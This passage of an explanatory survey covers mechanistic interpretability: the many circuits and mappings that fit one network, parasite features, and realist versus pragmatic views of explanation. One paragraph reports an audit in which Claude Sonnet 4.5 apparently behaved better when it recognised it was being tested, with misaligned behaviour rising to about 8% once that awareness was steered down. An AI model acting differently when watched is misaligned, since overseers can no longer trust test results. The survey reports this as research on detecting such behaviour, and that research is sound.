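Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first numbers are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits.

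Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network with more tasks has to use its units more efficiently.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search completely, so they searched only its final part, which had three inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. That part had 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

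### How different are the explanations?

Large circuit counts can exaggerate how many mechanisms fit the evidence. Suppose a perfect circuit leaves out ten units that do nothing. Adding any combination of them gives another perfect circuit, so there are 1,024 circuits but only one mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows formally that, unless a circuit has to be minimal, one can always get a new one by adding an idle variable or by describing the same activations in different coordinates.

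Two logical descriptions of a network can also differ only in cases that never arise. In the OR network, call a hidden unit "on" when its activation is above 0. The rules "the output is 1 if h1 is on" and "the output is 1 if h1 or h2 is on" both fit all four binary inputs. They disagree only when h2 is on and h1 is off, which no input produces.

Méloux and colleagues excluded some trivial variants, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, but their totals may include many others. The result for the two formulas is harder to dismiss, because the formulas compute XOR through different intermediate steps and both passed a test based on interventions. The circuit test was more lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone. In the network with A and B, three circuits passed the same kind of test, and interventions ruled out all but one.

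It is also unclear how the results carry over to large models. Wider layers increased the number of explanations and extra tasks reduced it, and language models have both very wide layers and many tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

### Many circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers who have found one can look for another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John. They used training to select connections that could do the task with all other connections set to 0, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both solved the task every time. Across 20 such searches, the subnetworks had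 an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms are active in the normal model, but their own results cast some doubt on this. Removing the first subnetwork leaves 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. If the second subnetwork were an independent mechanism, it should have kept the model working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second subnetwork works only when the search has switched off everything that interferes with it. Choosing which of about 32,500 connections to keep is a form of training, so the search may partly build a mechanism instead of finding one.

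They also found three connections that reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of them from the full model barely affects accuracy, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though they did find one for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately.

Circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using words from different frequency ranges. Two extractions from the same range shared as little as 38.5% of their combined connections, depending on the model. But the connections that seemed specific to one range improved performance on the others 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to follow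 two separate rules, so the tests can tell mechanisms apart. *Explanation Multiplicity*, which varied the analysis instead of the words, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Overlap alone therefore can't show how many mechanisms there are, and researchers have to test each circuit in the situations where the others came from.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models questions that required two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 selected units from the question "Who is the main character?" into the enemy question often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no unit in common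 could each reverse it alone.

This doesn't mean that those models had two mechanisms, because the units' effects roughly added up, so many combinations could change the answer. If each of 12 units lowers the right answer's lead by 0.5 and the lead is 1.8, any four are enough to change the answer, which gives 495 different sets of four. Consistent with this, separate subsets were common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data.

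### Mappings that can fit anything

The algorithm-first strategy has a further problem when the mapping is very flexible. Distributed alignment search usually rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates before copying some of them, but the theory behind the method allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under these conditions:

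- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

The OR network fails the second condition because (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a hidden state, but Sutter and colleagues argue that language models nearly meet it.

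Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after a given intervention, and select a state that makes the network produce that output. The mapping then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be able to produce the output.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with Pythia models on the task with two names. A flexible mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score from such a mapping is therefore no evidence that a model runs the algorithm. The mapping failed on names that were not in its training data, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some lookup tables. The theorem does not cover whether a mapping will generalise.

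Restricting the mapping avoids the problem, but each restriction is an assumption about how networks store information:

| Allowed mapping | Assumption |
|---|---|
| None, only the units themselves | Each variable has its own units |
| Rotations | Each variable has its own directions in activation space |
| Any reversible function | Variables may be stored in any form |

When the mapping was limited to rotations, accuracy in one Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear form, and rotations could miss an algorithm that uses it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be.

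*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings aren't completely safe either. Suppose a hidden state contains two values, gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and grammatical number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and the model chooses "is" or "are" using only grammatical number. An analyst describes the state with two new coordinates. The first is gender, and the second is grammatical number minus gender. "The man" has the state (−1, −1), which becomes (−1, 0) in the new coordinates, and "the woman" has the state (1, −1), which becomes (1, −2). Copying the first new coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 0), which translates back to the state (1, 1), so the model says "are". Gender therefore seems to control the verb, although the model doesn't use gender to choose it.

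This resembles the dormant pathways described earlier, except that in normal runs the model does use the direction that changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such a *parasite feature* in Llama 3.1 8B while testing a plausible hypothesis about how it adds two-digit numbers. Using a linear mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, they appeared to find a variable for carrying the one. Removing the two dimensions the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition, unless other parts made up for the loss.

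### Narrowing the choice

The most familiar remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends limiting the allowed explanations in this way to address underspecification. But this preference can select a false explanation. The simplest network that produces the OR network's outputs is its twin, which has one hidden unit instead of two. An analyst who saw only the outputs and preferred fewer units would therefore choose the twin's mechanism, which is wrong for the OR network. Simple explanations help to summarise behaviour compactly, but a trained network need not use the shortest method. Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues.

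Richer interventions are more promising because they bring new evidence. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 units to 0 while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the right answer's lead fell by 27%. The drop could mean that the units hold information about the particular country, or that they supply a constant signal the model needs for every question. Replacing their activations with ones from other capital questions had almost no effect, which supports the second explanation. For mappings, Sutter and colleagues moved the hidden state to many points and recorded the output at each. For a genuine feature, the hidden states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. With the parasite features, the hidden states for different inputs varied along one direction, but the output changed along another.

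Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, the theory that defines when an algorithm describes a network. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. In the network with two pathways, this would rule out an explanation that includes only A, because B can also change the output. But accounting for every state of a language model is a huge task, and the analyst would still have to restrict the mapping because of the theorem about flexible mappings.

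Another option is to require several criteria at once. In addition to the usual tests, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) requires a circuit to be consistent across inputs for the same task and to differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but largely the same for every task, while circuits made of single units were specific to their task but inconsistent across inputs. Adding criteria can therefore rule out every candidate explanation instead of leaving one.

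Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study which differences between explanations are harmless when each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, they prove that changing the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, and reordering the blocks, does not affect what an intervention on a whole block means. Any other change breaks at least one possible explanation based on those blocks.

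For example, two binary variables, x1 and x2, can be replaced with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. This loses no information, but recovering x1 now requires both y1 and y2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1 instead of setting a variable to a fixed value.

The theorem suggests aiming for unique blocks instead of unique coordinates, which fits the finding that sparse autoencoders reproduce groups of features better than individual ones. It doesn't show that a language model's blocks can be recovered. Other proofs establish recovery for some simpler kinds of model, under their own assumptions, and Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea only in a small synthetic experiment.

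When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. An analyst who had only set units to 0 in the network with A and B should report that either pathway is enough. An analyst who had seen only the outputs of the OR network should report that the network may detect two active inputs or two inactive ones.

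## Whether the evidence reveals a mechanism

Even when an explanation passes every test described so far, people may disagree about what the tests have established. Realists hold that a well-tested explanation describes the mechanism inside the network. Pragmatists hold that it is a useful model, and that people should judge it by how well it helps them predict and control the network's behaviour.

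The dispute mostly concerns mechanistic interpretability, which looks for explanations in a network's internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand, but notes that researchers don't yet share a formal definition of such a description.

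### The realist argument

The case for realism has three premises:

1. Anyone with a network's files can observe and alter its entire computation.
2. A hypothesis about that computation makes predictions that could turn out to be false.
3. If many varied predictions succeed, the hypothesis describes, at least approximately, what the network does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a version of this argument in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that a network that works on new inputs contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, in terms of what its parts represent and compute. An analyst's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations. Matching the outputs is not enough. For example, an explanation of the one-unit twin gives the right outputs for the small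 OR network on binary inputs, but no unit in the OR network has the activations that explanation describes.

Full access is an advantage over biology, since researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat the run and change any number in it. But they still have to work out what the numbers mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a complete mathematical description useless, on its own, for explaining what a language model does in a specific context. An explanation of a single network also may not explain a product's answer if the product combines several models or lets one use tools.

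Whether a hypothesis can fail depends on how precisely the analyst states it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. If the analyst never said whether "it computes OR" covers fractional inputs, they can call the small network's output of 0.6 for (0.3, 0.3) either a failure or an exception. Sutter and colleagues proved that a hypothesis can hardly fail if it comes with an unrestricted mapping. The analyst can avoid both problems by fixing the range of inputs, the permitted error and the kind of mapping before testing.

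Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the *no-miracles argument* to infer an explanation's truth from its success. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument about science in general. Satellite navigation depends on predictions from the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth predicted so well. Similarly, an explanation of a network is probably close to right if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions. Their example is an account of how a small transformer does modular arithmetic (adding as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2). They concede that some other explanations do worse when checked layer by layer.

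They also think that statistical tests like those of Shi and colleagues can provide this kind of support, though perhaps not at the significance levels researchers use in practice. None of the four circuits that Shi and colleagues took from trained models passed all three tests, so the argument doesn't yet vindicate those circuits.

The more serious difficulty is that rival explanations can succeed equally well. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of interpretations that fit one tiny XOR network, and by the law of likelihood, a success that all of them predict favours none of them over the others. The no-miracles argument doesn't establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief that the ideal explanation is unique. It can show that an explanation probably didn't succeed by accident, but not that every other explanation would have failed. Realists can therefore accept *The Dead Salmons of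 AI Interpretability* without giving up their view, as long as they recognise that they need evidence that singles out one algorithm.

The third premise is much more plausible if some of the successful predictions are about cases where the serious rival explanations predict different results. In the small network, copying h1 between runs ruled out the proposal that h1 only stores whether at least one input is 1, so "h1 counts the active inputs" became more than a convenient description.

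A network could also have a mechanism that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the name *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* to the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They accept that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this conjecture is false.

### Do different descriptions compete?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: what it computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how its hardware carries them out. The small network has a true description at each level. It computes OR, its algorithm counts the active inputs and corrects the count when there are two, and a processor carries this out by multiplying and adding stored numbers.

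Some explanations follow from others. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that a full account of a network's inputs and outputs already contains the answer to every question about how a prediction would have changed with a different input. People need separate answers only because the full account is usually too complex to grasp.

Two descriptions at the same level may not compete either. Suppose one analyst describes the small network's hidden state as a count, h1, and a correction, h2, whose difference is the output. Another uses a = h1 − 2h2 and b = h2, whose sum is the output. On binary inputs, a detects exactly one active input and b detects two, as in the sparse autoencoder example. Each analyst can translate every hidden state into the other's terms, so no change to the hidden state can show that one of them is wrong. The network does apply ReLU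 to h1 and h2 separately, whereas a is a combination that the analyst calculates. That is a reason to prefer h1 and h2 when explaining how the hidden state arises, but not when explaining what the output layer does with it. Joshi and colleagues similarly treat identifiability as a question of what structure the evidence lets one recover, not of which entities exist.

Williams and colleagues reject the "One True Decomposition", the idea that a network has a single correct division into parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event or ask how ion channels produce it, and neither level is more real than the other. They therefore suggest that a larger sparse autoencoder may not have failed when it splits one feature into several finer ones. Researchers who want to control outputs may need a different division of the network from those who want to detect deception.

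This is a good reason not to demand a single list of parts, but usefulness alone is a lenient standard. Autoencoders with partly random directions edited a language model about as well as fully trained ones, so we can't conclude from successful edits that a division reflects anything the model learned. Some descriptions also contradict each other. For example, at most one of the accounts of the OR network and its twin is true of a given network. In general, two explanations compete if they predict different results for the same measurement or intervention.

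### Explanations as tools

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, built to answer certain questions. The analyst has to choose the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and a measure of error. There is no single correct choice, but once the analyst has made it, which explanation has the lowest error is an objective matter, so some explanations are still better than others.

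Two large laboratories have moved in a pragmatic direction. In December 2025, the team at one of them, Google DeepMind, announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on which success would indicate progress towards the real goal. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a better score meant. They learned more from testing specific predictions, such as whether probes built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false. They don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time.

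Their main example of useful work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without a complete account of how the model recognises a test. But the increase is evidence that the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested only if subtracting the vector reduced that awareness, rather than disturbing the model's behaviour in some other way. Even this practical result therefore depends on a claim about what happened inside the model.

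A year later, Anthropic's team reported a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to break networks into interpretable components and so understand their mechanisms fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

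These decisions are evidence that complete reverse engineering is slow, but not that networks lack mechanisms. Some of the new work requires realist answers, which describe what actually happened in a particular run. For example, Anthropic's team investigates why models have misbehaved, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The history of scurvy shows the risk of relying on a remedy without knowing why it works. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) recounts how the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cure the disease, and how the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. Unexplained failures continued for more than a century. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper tubes or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the remedy less effective. The discovery of vitamin C explained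 the failures and led to a cheap synthetic treatment. Without an idea of the mechanism, it was hard to know that boiling was worth testing. This answers a pragmatist who says that a better test of the remedy would have included boiled juice. Similarly, a steering vector may work on a proxy task and fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues argue that we need causal assumptions to say when success on a proxy should carry over.

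### Are these scientific explanations?

Some philosophers doubt that the word "explanation" belongs here. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to deep networks as well as to any natural phenomenon. The three held that adding steps to an explanation may make it harder to follow but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

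Páez discusses Carl Hempel's account most. In this account, one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts, all of which must be true. Erasmus and colleagues use the network's weights and architecture as the laws and the input values as the facts. Deriving the small network's output at (1, 1), by computing 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 − 1 = 1, would then be a complete scientific explanation.

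Páez answers that the claim is trivial if it means only that something in the network produced the output, and false if it means that people can always give a true account of what did. One of Páez's reasons is that many settings of the parameters predict equally well, so nobody can verify which of them produced the output. This is a problem for someone who has to infer the parameters from data, but not for someone who can read them in the network's files. Páez also says that a list of weights is a collection of particular facts and lacks the generality of a law. Yet earlier in the chapter, Páez compares a model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

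Two of the four accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues chose are causal. Páez objects that a network's operations are mathematical, so talk of causes inside it is only an analogy. Interventions weaken this objection, because setting h1 to 0 provides the kind of information that Woodward's account requires. Páez accepts that an account like Woodward's suits machine learning better than those four, although it has its own problems.

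Páez is more convincing about how much a derivation helps its reader. Nobody could learn much from a derivation for a large network, and Erasmus and colleagues say they make no claim about the quality of such explanations, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. Páez proposes dropping the word "explanation" and aiming for understanding, which people show by what they can do. Someone who understands a system can say what would have happened in other circumstances, repair the system or even exploit its weaknesses. Forward simulation tests one of these abilities.

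In a 2019 passage that Páez quotes, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. The argument is strong against a surrogate for a whole network, but weaker against modest claims, which can leave out details and still be exact.

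Räz worries that the simple models Rudin recommends may predict less accurately, which would also make them less faithful to the world. But recent results suggest that the loss in accuracy is small for data in tables, and in that case Räz thinks people should prefer the interpretable model. A lender can often do this, but someone who needs a program to write fluent text can't, because nobody has a readable list of rules that does it.

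### Five steps from observation to mechanism

Hu and colleagues offer a procedure that realists and pragmatists could both use. Its starting point is that every finding depends on how researchers measured it. Zhang and Nanda's experiments are an example, since adding noise to a prompt and swapping its words gave different pictures of where GPT-2 XL processes facts. The choice of measurement is therefore part of the evidence for any interpretation. Five principles follow:

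1. *Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.* In the prefrontal cortex of the brain, researchers could still decode information about a task from a population of neurons after they had excluded the neurons that were individually selective for it. Finding selective neurons therefore doesn't show that the brain organises the information neuron by neuron.
2. *Separate what is represented from what is used.* If later parts of the system use some information, changing it should change their activity or the behaviour in the expected way.
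3. *Separate relevance from role.* The effect of silencing the zebra finches' song region would by itself suggest that the region produces the song. But the birds recover from permanent damage to it, so they can evidently sing without it.
4. *Separate role from organisation.* Knowing what each part does leaves open how the parts depend on each other. In the mice that had to remember a movement, this became clear only when researchers compared silencing one half of a brain region with silencing both.
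5. *Look for what stays constant.* In some language models, the algorithm of a circuit stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. A result like this may send researchers back to the first principle with a different unit.

Researchers still disagree about which unit to analyze. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that neurons, the individual units of a network, are a good choice after all. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), about 90% of the neurons Cammarata audited in Qwen3-32B seemed to have one main function, and about 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds up, a whole network may be much easier to understand than researchers had assumed, although Africa calls the most optimistic version highly speculative. By Hu and colleagues' principles, the finding would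 also be only a start, because a neuron that reliably responds to one thing may still have little effect on the output.

A search for constants would keep only what the OR network and its twin have in common, namely that both compute OR, and would discard both mechanisms. That is reasonable for a general theory of such networks, but explaining how one particular network reached its output requires the details that vary.

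### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to learn about the world from a network, for example by asking which features of a protein or a patient it relies on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this requires a further step, even when the model is reliable (its predictions match what happens) and the explanation is faithful (it matches the model). Both conditions can be met without anyone checking whether the model works in the same way as the phenomenon.

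Suppose a lamp lights when either of two switches is closed, because the switches are on parallel wires. A small network predicts the lamp perfectly, and "it counts the closed switches and corrects the count" is a perfectly faithful explanation of the network. But nothing in the wiring counts anything, so the explanation doesn't describe how the lamp works. More accurate predictions or a more detailed explanation of the network wouldn't help, because both are already perfect.

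The lamp shows that perfect prediction doesn't require a shared mechanism. This also weakens another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's no-miracles arguments, that successful networks would be miraculous unless their internal representations and computations corresponded, at least approximately, to entities and laws in the world. A network predicting the lamp does have to keep track of the switches, so the argument is more plausible for what a network represents than for how it computes.

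AlphaFold2, a DeepMind network, predicts the structure of proteins from their amino acid sequences well enough to have earned its developers a Nobel Prize. Boge and Mosig quote a critic who says that it evades the question of how proteins fold, because it finds correlations between sequence and structure in about 170,000 known examples. They agree that it has improved scientists' knowledge of protein shapes without explaining why proteins fold as they do.

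They are still optimistic that methods for explaining networks can help explain the world, if scientists turn the results into testable claims. In particle physics, researchers suspected that a network was using certain physical quantities it hadn't been given explicitly. Adding those quantities to its training data hardly improved its performance, while removing the information about them from the data ruined its performance. This is good evidence that the information matters for the task and that the network had learned it on its own, although it doesn't show how the network stored it.

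Philosophers distinguish between *how-possibly* explanations, which describe a way a phenomenon could arise, and *how-actually* explanations, which describe how it does arise. Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't by themselves support a how-actually claim. Even a how-possibly claim needs outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from similar systems or the prospect of a test, since the model may depend on a coincidence in its training data. Hu and colleagues likewise regard a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which scientists must test with new data or experiments that don't rely on the model. In the lamp example, the experiment is to cut one of the two wires and see which switch still works.
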